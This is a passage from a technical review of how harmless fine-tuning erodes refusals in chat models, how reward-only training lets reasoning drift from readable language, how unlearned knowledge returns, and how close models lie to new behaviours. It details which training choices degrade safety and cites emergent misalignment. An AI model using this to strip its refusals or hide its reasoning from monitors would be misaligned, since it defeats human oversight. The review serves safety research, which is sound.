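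Newer models have the same weakness to very different degrees. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless data sets and three random seeds. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general instructions raised compliance the most, with a median rise of 22 points for the Alpaca data set. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points, but the mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

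The details of training evidently matter too. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems, whereas Cao's versions of that model kept refusing. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken guard models, which screen text for harmful content. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), it raised the success rate of attacks on them from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent.

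Most of these rates come from other models that judge the answers. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) advises developers to have a native speaker check a sample, because fine-tuning can change both how harmful the answers are and how a judge interprets them. Cao and colleagues used two judges from different model families, and the judges agreed on 98.7 per cent of the answers from models fine-tuned with LoRA, a common type of small adapter.

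### Why random wandering is too weak

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, calculated how much damage undirected movement would do. Suppose that refusals depend on d directions in a weight space of n dimensions. A random step favours no direction, so on average each receives 1/n of the step's squared length, and the sensitive directions together receive

d/n.

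For 100 sensitive directions and 7 billion weights, this is 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

Near the original weights, the harm grows with the square of the distance moved in the sensitive directions. If these directions are all equally sensitive, a random step does on average one 70-millionth of the harm of an equally long step within them. This ratio stays the same over repeated random steps, so a random walk would need 70 million times as many steps to do the same harm as a random walk confined to the sensitive directions.

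The conclusion does not depend much on the choice of 100. With a million sensitive directions, the share would still be only one in 7,000. Adapters have fewer weights for random movement to spread over, but those in *Lost in Refusal* have 30.2 million, so with 100 sensitive directions the share would still be about three in a million.

Fine-tuning is also short. Cao's runs lasted 200 steps, far too few for noise-induced bias to move the weights a long way. In runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance typically rose by 22 points, 9 of them in the first 25 steps. Chance did affect how much refusals weakened, since the three seeds for the same model and data differed by a median of 5 points and at most 26. But random wandering cannot explain why refusals weaken so often and so quickly.

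### A path that bends

Springer and colleagues propose that the curvature of the new task's loss steers the weights into the sensitive directions. The first step may have almost no component along these directions, but the gradient changes as the weights move.

Two weights are enough to show this. Let x be a weight that the new task uses and y a weight that refusals depend on, both starting at zero. Suppose that the new task's loss near the start is

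−x − 0.1xy,

and that the harm to refusals is 50y². At the start, the loss has no slope along y, so descent changes only x. Once x has grown, the slope along y is −0.1x, and descent raises y as well. After a time t, x is about t and y is about 0.05t², so the harm is about 0.125t⁴. It is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2. Doubling the time has multiplied it by 16.

In general, as in the derivation of the effective loss, smooth descent for a short time t moves the weights by about −tg + (t²/2)Hg, where g and H are now the new task's gradient and Hessian at the start. Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, Hg may have one. If it does, movement in those directions grows as t², and the harm grows as the square of that movement, or t⁴.

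Springer and colleagues prove this fourth-power law under several assumptions. Refusals must be at their optimum before fine-tuning and depend on a few directions of high curvature. The first gradient must have almost no component along those directions, while Hg must have more than a negligible one. They therefore assume the bending rather than derive it for real tasks. The proof also treats training as smooth descent without noise and covers only an early period of unspecified length. If the first gradient points partly along the high-curvature directions, the harm grows with t² from the start, and doubling the time multiplies it by only four.

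Their experiments test other parts of the theory. In two small language models, the curvature associated with safe answers was indeed concentrated in a few directions. They then fine-tuned the models on seven data sets and measured how far each finished weight change extended into those directions. After full fine-tuning, this overlap mostly separated the data sets that did great damage from those that did less, but with adapters it did not. They did not measure how the harm grew over time, or Hg, which would have required too much computation. A large overlap at the end of training could come from a bent path or from a gradient that pointed into those directions from the beginning.

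The available evidence on timing fits the law poorly. If harm had grown with the fourth power of time throughout Cao's runs, only 1/4,096 of it would have appeared after an eighth of the steps, but about 40 per cent of the rise in compliance had occurred by then. This does not refute the law, because the compliance rate is a different measure of harm from the one in the law, and the law may stop applying very early. But most of the damage in these runs did not come from a long acceleration.

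In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and measured how far its weights moved towards those of a version trained on harmful answers. The movement was fast at first and then slowed, whereas a path that gradually bent in that direction should start slowly. A safety score fell only from 5 to 4 during the fast movement, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. This suggests that the new task pushed the weights in a harmful direction from the start, and that they could move a limited distance that way with little loss of safety. However, harmful answers and harmless instruction data both teach a model to answer directly, so part of the shared movement may have little to do with harm.

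### From recognising harm to refusing

A model could stop refusing because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because the distinction no longer leads to a refusal. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the original models' internal activity to distinguish the two kinds of request, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the classifiers worked as well as before in all 138 versions. But just before the answer began, versions with weaker refusals kept a median of only 38 per cent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87 per cent in the others.

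Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar conclusion by other methods. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training until it refused every request in their test. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, the model gave harmful answers to 59.6 per cent of those requests. The internal signal for refusal was still present, but a signal for compliance now outweighed it. Making each answer begin with an apology reduced the rate to 2.1 per cent without changing the weights.

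They place the damage in the last layers, which link the recognition of harm to refusal. Fine-tuning made the safety-related curvature in one part of the last layer 11.2 times as large, but the curvature for a science quiz only 1.2 times as large. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity after the last layer with the safe model's, it regained 96.9 per cent of its preference for refusing. This second test is weak evidence for the location, because that activity determines the next word almost directly, so replacing it would restore the preference wherever the damage had occurred. In Cao's models, the difference between weakened and intact refusals appeared earlier, between 30 and 69 per cent of the way through the layers.

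An older explanation is that the damage comes from individual training examples whose gradients conflict with refusal. Luxi He and colleagues in 2024 and Zihan Guan and colleagues in 2025 found that some harmless examples are much more damaging than others. Guo and colleagues tested whether the damage depends on such examples by fine-tuning three versions of Llama on the 100 examples with the least conflict. When they chose the examples using He's measure of conflict, the rate of harmful answers was 53 to 55 per cent, compared with 63 to 83 per cent for random examples. When they used Guan's measure, the rate was lower than with random examples in two versions but higher in the third. Conflicting examples can therefore make the damage worse, but refusals also collapse without them.

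These explanations are compatible. The one based on conflict covers which examples push the model away from refusing, the one based on curvature covers how that push changes during training, and the one based on layers covers which part of the computation fails. In all three, refusals weaken as a by-product of gradient descent on another task.

### Reasoning that no reward keeps readable

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers improve this ability with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, often rewarding only a correct final answer. The wording of the reasoning can then change without affecting the reward, as long as the answers stay correct.

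Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that such a reward sets no limit on how far the text can depart from human language, whereas supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written examples, does. The proof concerns what each method permits, so they also trained three small models on school mathematics problems with both methods, using five seeds each. To measure readability, they had other models guess the final answer from part of the reasoning, without showing them the problem.

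The Llama and Gemma models' reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even between versions with similar accuracy. For the Qwen model, the two methods gave almost equally readable text. Qwen could already solve most of the problems it would eventually solve, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after the answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language changes when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems. Three models is a small sample, but the result counts against free drift, because the reward constrained Qwen's wording no more than the others'.

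The unrewarded text is also not always neutral. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Arun Jose in which removing unreadable passages from the reasoning of large models considerably reduced their performance. Such passages help produce the answer, so training can favour them indirectly. In other cases the reasoning may matter little. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding answers alone does not ensure that a model's reasoning affects its answers. Studies are difficult to compare because researchers define readability in different ways, as *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

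The best evidence for an undirected component comes from comparing training runs with different seeds. Llama and Gemma models from different reinforcement-learning runs followed one another's reasoning less well than models from different supervised runs did. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run had developed its own usage. But the supervised runs had all copied the same written solutions, which would make them more alike anyway, and the reasoning from the reinforcement-learning runs may have been harder for any model to follow.

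### Values after fine-tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that four language models expressed during training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca instead hardly changed that share but raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. Neither data set was designed to teach a view on immigration, but both contain answers that express or avoid one.

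Developers often follow this stage with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the standard data, the two answers in a pair usually express similar values, so the training puts little pressure on the model's values. With such data, the shares of supportive, neutral and opposed answers changed by between 0 and 27 percentage points across three subjects and three training methods, and most of the changes were small. Preference training on pairs built to differ in values could change a model's opinions substantially. Values that drifted freely would have changed whether or not the pairs differed in this way.

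### What holds behaviour in place

The most direct countermeasure is to mix examples of refusals into the new training data, so the loss rises when refusals weaken. In the model with weights x and y, suppose these examples add 5y², a tenth of the harm, to the loss. At t = 2, y is then about 0.02 instead of 0.2, and the harm is about 0.02 instead of 2.

Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data only partly preserved safety behaviour in experiments by Qi and colleagues. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 5.5 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 31.8 per cent after fine-tuning on the Alpaca data. With 250 safety examples added to that data, the rate was 21.8 per cent, and with 1,000 it was 22.1. Safety training after fine-tuning worked better in experiments by Guo and colleagues. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples,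 and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. *Lost in Refusal* suggests mixing in several copies of a few dozen of the model's own earlier refusals, but advises developers to check that the model does not begin to refuse harmless requests.

Developers can also restrict how the weights move. Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA and with ASAM, a method that steers training towards flat regions of the loss. The table gives the share of harmful answers, which was 6.2 per cent before fine-tuning:

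| Method | 100 harmless examples | 5,000 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% |

LoRA delayed the damage but did not prevent it, and seeking flat regions helped little in this model. But when Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 100 mathematics problems, it became slightly more harmful with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

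Developers can also penalise differences between the new model's outputs and the original's. This directly protects behaviour only on the kinds of input used to compute the penalty, so a penalty computed on mathematics problems may do little to preserve refusals. It can also reduce performance on the task. Sullivan and Koller proved that any limit on the departure from human language lowers the highest reward a model can reach, but this does not prove that readable reasoning must reduce performance. Their measure of departure includes the final answer, and the highest reward requires complete certainty about one answer, which counts as an unlimited departure even if the reasoning stays readable.

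Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, kept reasoning closer to the original model without such a loss. During training, the model and a frozen copy of its original version took turns at random writing the words of a solution, and only the model's own words were used to update it. Reasoning that the copy could not continue was therefore less likely to earn a reward. On its own, the trained model solved competition problems about as well as one trained in the ordinary way. When it alternated reasoning steps with the frozen copy, it kept 99.8 per cent of its solo score, compared with 94.3 per cent for the ordinary model. Its reasoning was only slightly more predictable to the copy than the ordinary model's. Adding a penalty for departing from the copy did not achieve the same combination of ability and compatibility.

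Null-space constraints allow only weight changes that leave a chosen set of internal results unchanged. Suppose part of a layer computes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, and a harmful request produces h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2. Raising w₁ by 0.2 and lowering w₂ by 0.1 leaves the result for that request the same, but changes the result for an input with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 by 0.2. Training on a new task can use weight changes like these while the response to the harmful request stays fixed.

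*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) applies this idea to the activity that harmful requests produce, and reports less harmful behaviour with equal or better accuracy on the new tasks. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reverses the idea by restricting safety training to changes that leave general abilities intact.

Springer and colleagues object that a constraint fixed at the start becomes outdated, because the sensitive directions change as the weights move. This is a serious problem for methods that only remove the harmful part of the first gradient. An exact null-space constraint on every layer would avoid the problem for the requests used to construct the constraint, because the internal activity they produce could not change, however long training lasted. The constraint would cover other harmful requests only to the extent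 that they produce similar activity.

Constraints can also make the new task harder to learn. *RefusalGuard* restricts changes to the internal activity associated with refusal. In models trained on mathematics problems, it preserved safety much better than an ordinary adapter. In a separate test with harmful training data, a Qwen model with RefusalGuard solved 63.5 per cent of mathematics problems, compared with 72.5 per cent for one with an ordinary adapter.

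## Measurements of how near a model lies to a target behaviour

Some chat models begin to answer harmful requests within 25 steps of harmless fine-tuning, which suggests that the weights of a model that complies lie close to those of a model that refuses. "Close" can mean that the distance between the two weight settings is short, that their outputs are similar, that a few training examples are enough to get from one to the other, or that random changes to the weights often produce the new behaviour. These measures can disagree, and none of them alone shows that continued training would reach the behaviour.

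### Distance between weights

The most direct measure is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of weights. This distance depends on the scale of the weights. On the curve w₁·w₂ = 1, the settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) are 1.12 apart but compute the same function. Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the output by 10 per cent at (1, 1) but doubles it at (10, 0.1).

Distance is more informative when researchers compare several changes to the same network. The clearest evidence comes from unlearning, or training a model to lose particular knowledge without starting from scratch. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on 50,000 small photographs, then tried to remove the influence of 500 unusual ones. A network that had never seen those 500 classified about half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods reduced accuracy to about the same level.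 They then continued training on only the remaining photographs. With some methods, accuracy on the removed photographs returned to nearly 100 per cent, while the network that had never seen them stayed at about half.

The methods that had moved the weights furthest from the original generally resisted this return best. One of the most resistant methods added random noise to every weight and then repaired the network by further training. The most resistant networks were also the least accurate on new photographs.

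Distance predicts much less in language models. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared two unlearning methods that had moved a Llama model of 3 billion weights almost the same distance, 1.49 and 1.51. After the models were retrained on a mixture of forgotten and other material, a score for how much forgotten text they could reproduce rose by 0.70 with the first method and 0.20 with the second. Across 30 unlearned models, this rise had a rank correlation of −0.36 with distance and −0.78 with a measure of which weights had moved. Without the six models made by the team's own method, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.74.

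The location of a change matters because a weight's gradient contains the activity of its input as a factor. If that input is active only on the forgotten text, training on other text hardly changes the weight, so even a small edit there can last. Chen and colleagues also left out models that unlearning had ruined, which can look resistant only because they no longer work. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found versions of Llama-3.1-8B that recovered little forgotten knowledge because their general abilities had collapsed.

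### Change in outputs

Comparing outputs avoids the problem of scale. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If one model gives each possible answer a probability p and the other gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all answers. Suppose that a fine-tuned model complies with a certain request half the time and the original does so once in a thousand times. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original is then

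0.5·ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.999) ≈ 2.76.

Researchers normally average this divergence over many prompts. If only one prompt in 10,000 is a request of this kind and the models agree on the rest, the average is 0.0003, and the difference is easy to miss. A harmless habit can raise the average much more. If a model opens every answer with "Certainly" and the original did so 1 per cent of the time, the divergence is at least ln 100, or about 4.6, on every prompt.

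A small change inside a model can also produce a large change in its outputs. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), unlearning mainly altered the internal activity of the later layers and left the first two thirds nearly unchanged. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that removing one fixed direction from the activity of a single layer restored part of an unlearned model's accuracy on biology questions, whereas random vectors of the same length had no effect. The model was evidently nearer to recovering this knowledge than one would judge from its answers alone.

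### Examples and steps of fine-tuning

Researchers can also measure how much training a model needs to reach a behaviour. They have to compare this amount with what a model that never had the ability needs, and even then the result can mislead. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning suppressed some rules of an artificial grammar with several levels, and the researchers then trained the network on the original grammar again. After shorter fine-tuning, the network relearned the higher-level rules much faster than a new network learned them, but long fine-tuning removed this advantage. The lowest-level rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because training first had to undo the suppression.

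Speed and extent of recovery are also different quantities. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes a measure of how accessible forgotten knowledge is before any retraining. This measure had a rank correlation of −0.70 with the number of steps needed for recovery but only +0.35 with the amount recovered. Recovery is also faster in some directions of internal activity than in others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proves that the rate in each direction is proportional to the variance along it. By the time retraining has undone 10 per cent of the change in one direction, it has undone about 34 per cent in a direction with four times the variance.

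### The fewest trainable numbers that are enough

If training only a few numbers in a model can produce a behaviour, the model must already contain most of what that behaviour requires. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, cite an extreme case from John Morris and colleagues, who trained only 13 numbers in a Qwen2.5 model and reached 91 per cent on school mathematics problems. At 16 bits each, those numbers hold 208 bits, far too little to store a method of solving such problems. The result depended on rewarding correct answers, since training on written solutions needed 100 to 1,000 times as many numbers.

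In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested a similar idea on 18 language models. Their "shift adapter" adds one vector to the internal activity after each layer. The vector is the same for every input, so any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the original model. Across 17 tasks, average accuracy was 0.746 with the shift adapter, 0.745 with an ordinary rank-8 LoRA adapter and 0.620 without adaptation. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the shift adapter had about 40,000 trainable parameters and the LoRA adapter had 9.2 million.

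Some of the gain probably came from learning which labels a task expects. On one topic-classification task, accuracy rose from 51 to 98.5 per cent, while on a set of very hard expert questions it rose only from about 21 to 28 per cent.

Even a constant vector can store new facts. In one test, a lookup table assigned each letter of the alphabet an unrelated word, so the model could not have learned the pairs in pretraining. After training on 8 of the 26 letters, the shift adapter correctly answered 28 per cent of the prompts with those letters and 0.1 per cent of the prompts with the other 18. With larger tables, a shift adapter could hold about 200 entries. Training on 8 examples of a trait such as answering in French, however, gave 59 per cent of the full improvement on new prompts. Success with few trainable numbers is therefore evidence of an existing ability only if it extends to cases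 the training examples did not cover.

The same contrast appeared inside trained LoRA adapters. When Gröger and colleagues kept only the part of an adapter's effect that was the same for all inputs, the adapter retained 92 per cent of its gain on simple operations such as repeating the last word, but 64 per cent on the lookup table.

A model can move nearer to a target behaviour during pretraining. After OLMo-2-7B had seen 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make it write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while an adapter that applied a constant shift succeeded with only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter matched LoRA. The model had probably learned the scripts by then, so adaptation only had to select one.

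### The barrier on a straight path

The loss barrier between two weight settings is the highest loss on the straight line between them, minus the loss at the worse end. On the curve w₁·w₂ = 1, the barrier is 0.016 between (1, 1) and (2, ½), but 0.32 between (2, ½) and (½, 2), although the model behaves the same way at all three settings. By contrast, the line *a* + *b* = 1 in the model of dogs and snow has no barrier in training loss, yet the models at its two ends give different outputs for a fox in the snow.

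The height of the barrier between two models depends on which loss researchers measure. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) connected an ordinary image classifier by a path to one trained to resist deliberately misleading images. Loss on ordinary images showed no barrier along the path, but loss on misleading images did.

In the experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues, the networks that easily recovered the removed photographs generally had no barrier between them and the original network. But networks trained specifically to create a barrier resisted recovery less well than networks that had moved further from the original, so distance predicted resistance better than the presence of a barrier did.

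### Solution density

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured nearness without choosing a direction in advance. They added independent random noise to every weight of a pretrained model and tested whether it did better on a task. If s is the model's score, θ its weights and ε the random change, the solution density for a margin m is

the probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m.

Each weight's noise had a standard deviation σ of 0.001. The method resembles counting the traits next to a point on a neutral network, except that each perturbation changes all the weights at once.

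The researchers applied 1,000 perturbations to each of several Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. Density rose with model size, and so did the density of perturbations that improved accuracy by a clear margin. In a set of 500 perturbations, the share that at least matched the original model rose from 0 to 64 per cent on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. On Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8 to 60 per cent.

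If a score changed in exact proportion to the change in weights, half of all perturbations would raise it, because every harmful perturbation has an equally likely opposite that helps. A share near 60 per cent, which includes ties, may therefore mean mainly that large models tolerate the noise. The densities for larger margins of improvement are better evidence that improved models lie nearby.

Gan and Isola scored 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. The perturbations that helped most on one task often harmed others, and this specialisation increased with model size. They measured specialisation as one minus the average correlation between the tasks' rankings. This measure would also approach one if the scores differed only by chance, so part of the increase could reflect smaller real differences between perturbations in larger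 models. However, perturbations with similar strengths formed clusters, which suggests that chance is not the whole explanation.

Pretraining was essential, because perturbing untrained networks practically never produced a useful model. A small network that predicts curves had varied solutions near its weights after training on many kinds of curve, but little variety there after training on straight lines alone.

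The researchers turned the finding into a training method, RandOpt, which tries up to 5,000 perturbations, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. It matched or exceeded standard reinforcement learning in most tests that used equal training computation, although in most of the comparisons only RandOpt used voting. Part of the gain came from better formatting. For one model on GSM8K, correcting the format of answers that were already right added 19.0 percentage points, and solving problems the original model had got wrong added 12.3.

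### How wide a target must be

A success rate of one in 1,000 sounds low, but repeated tries soon make up for it. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Success at that rate is surprising in a space of 7 billion weights, where a random direction is typically almost at right angles to any given direction. The cosine between them is about 1/√(7 billion), or 0.000012. Noise with σ = 0.001 moves the weights a total distance of about 84, but only about 0.001 along the given direction. If a behaviour required the weights to move even roughly in one particular direction, random perturbations would almost never produce it.

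The target must therefore be very wide. Suppose that the behaviour appears once the weights have moved 0.0031 along one direction, regardless of how they move in the others. Noise with σ = 0.001 would then produce the behaviour about once in 1,000 tries. If the required distance were ten times as large, the chance would be practically zero, although gradient descent could still cover the distance of 0.031 quickly. A high solution density is thus good evidence that a behaviour is near, but finding a density of zero does little to show that it is far.

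Gröger and colleagues found support for this picture when they scaled and rotated their trained vectors. A vector usually kept at least half of its gain when they shrank it to 0.61 of its length or rotated it by 50 degrees. Such a rotation leaves 0.64 of the length along the trained direction, so the added sideways movement apparently did little harm. Random search still rarely succeeded on their nine behaviours. After 300 perturbations per noise level, it found improved versions for 17 per cent of the model-behaviour pairs with the widest targets and for none of those with the narrowest. It failed on three behaviours in all 18 models, although trained vectors produced all three kinds of behaviour that the team tested.

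### Are there really experts nearby?

Some perturbations improve a model and others score well only by luck, so a test on new problems is needed to tell them apart. When Cendra and colleagues chose the best of 1,000 perturbations of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on GSM8K, the perturbed model's accuracy on new problems was 66.1 per cent, compared with 61.5 for the original. On harder mathematics problems, the chosen perturbations scored 5 points above the original on the problems used for selection but about 1 point below it on new ones.

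Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains from voting and then obtained most of them without changing the model. They added a random constant to the score the model gives each possible next token, kept the same constants for all questions, and selected and combined the best sets as in RandOpt. On competition mathematics, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, while perturbing the weights reached 74.7 with the same number of tries. With 5,000 tries each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was significantly better on three of the other six.

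Voting explains much of the gain. A majority vote among ordinary random answers from the same model, without selection, reached 77.7 per cent. Selection mattered more in weaker models, whose typical answers are less reliable.

Dufour and colleagues also approximated the effect of small weight changes by assuming that the output scores change in proportion to them. At σ = 0.001, this approximation reproduced 89.7 per cent of the changes in the model's preferred next token. They infer that perturbations mainly shift the output scores, without creating a different internal computation. But those shifts can vary between inputs, unlike their random constants, so the agreement does not show that weight perturbations change behaviour in the same way as the constants do.

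Their results show that the voting gains can be explained without nearby experts, but they do not rule such experts out. The language experiments used models with up to 7 billion weights, whereas the original density measurements went up to 32 billion. Adding a constant to the output scores is a very small change to a model. If it improves performance, better behaviour is still near, though it may differ from the original only in a preference for certain tokens.

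### Near, favoured by training, or reachable by drift

A model can be near a behaviour without training or drift taking it there. Where training takes the model depends on the slope of the actual training loss, and where drift takes it depends on which weight changes leave that loss unchanged.

| Measure | Is the behaviour near? | Would training go there? | Would drift go there? |
|---|---|---|---|
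| Weight distance | Only if the scales are comparable | Does not say | Gives a minimum distance to cover |
| KL divergence | Only on the inputs tested | Does not say | Does not say |
| Examples or steps needed | Yes, with a suitable control | Only if they come from the training in question | Does not say |
| Fewest trainable numbers | Yes, if they cannot store the behaviour | Does not say | Suggests that few combinations must change |
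| Barrier on a straight path | Weak evidence | A high barrier makes the direct route unlikely | A low one in training loss shows a possible route |
| Share of random perturbations | Yes, if the share is high | Does not say | Only if training loss stays level |

The recovery of the removed photographs is direct evidence about training, because the continued training used none of them. Siddiqui and colleagues found a weaker recovery when they replaced the retained photographs with new ones from the same classes. This suggests that the slopes of the loss on the original training data restored the old answers, since random wandering would depend less on which photographs were used. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) proposes a more specific test, which measures how much of the weight change during retraining is parallel to the earlier change that erased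 the knowledge. If a large part is parallel, training is reversing the erasure. Otherwise, the weights have moved some other way, perhaps at random.

Solution density is the closest of these measures to a test of drift, but it does not require perturbations to preserve the original training loss, which is the main condition. Many of the specialists became worse at other tasks. A suitable test would count only perturbations that keep the training loss unchanged and can be reached without raising it along the way. It would also move the weights as SGD does, instead of adding equal noise to every weight.

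RandOpt also differs from drift during training in that it tests every perturbation and keeps the best. Training would not select for an unrewarded behaviour, so a network that drifted into one would usually drift out again.

### Skills and goals

Almost all of these measurements concern skills or knowledge: solving problems, recalling facts, or answering in a particular language or format. The personas that Gröger and colleagues trained, such as a pirate and a grumpy critic, are a little closer to goals, but they are mainly ways of speaking.

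Emergent misalignment is the closest case that has been measured. Training a single rank-1 adapter on a few thousand narrow examples can produce it, so a broad change in disposition can be near as measured by adapter rank and number of examples. But this evidence comes from training that pushes the model toward the change. No published study appears to have measured the solution density of a goal, or the share of a low-loss set in which the model has that goal.

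Such a measurement would need a test that models rarely pass by luck. Suppose a perturbed model without any goal picks the answer that fits the goal 20 per cent of the time. It would pass a test of five independent questions with probability 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,100, so among 1,000 such models there would be a 27 per cent chance of at least one pass. With 20 questions, lucky passes would be negligible if the questions covered different situations. Researchers would then have to test the successful models in new situations and check that their loss on the original training data had not risen.
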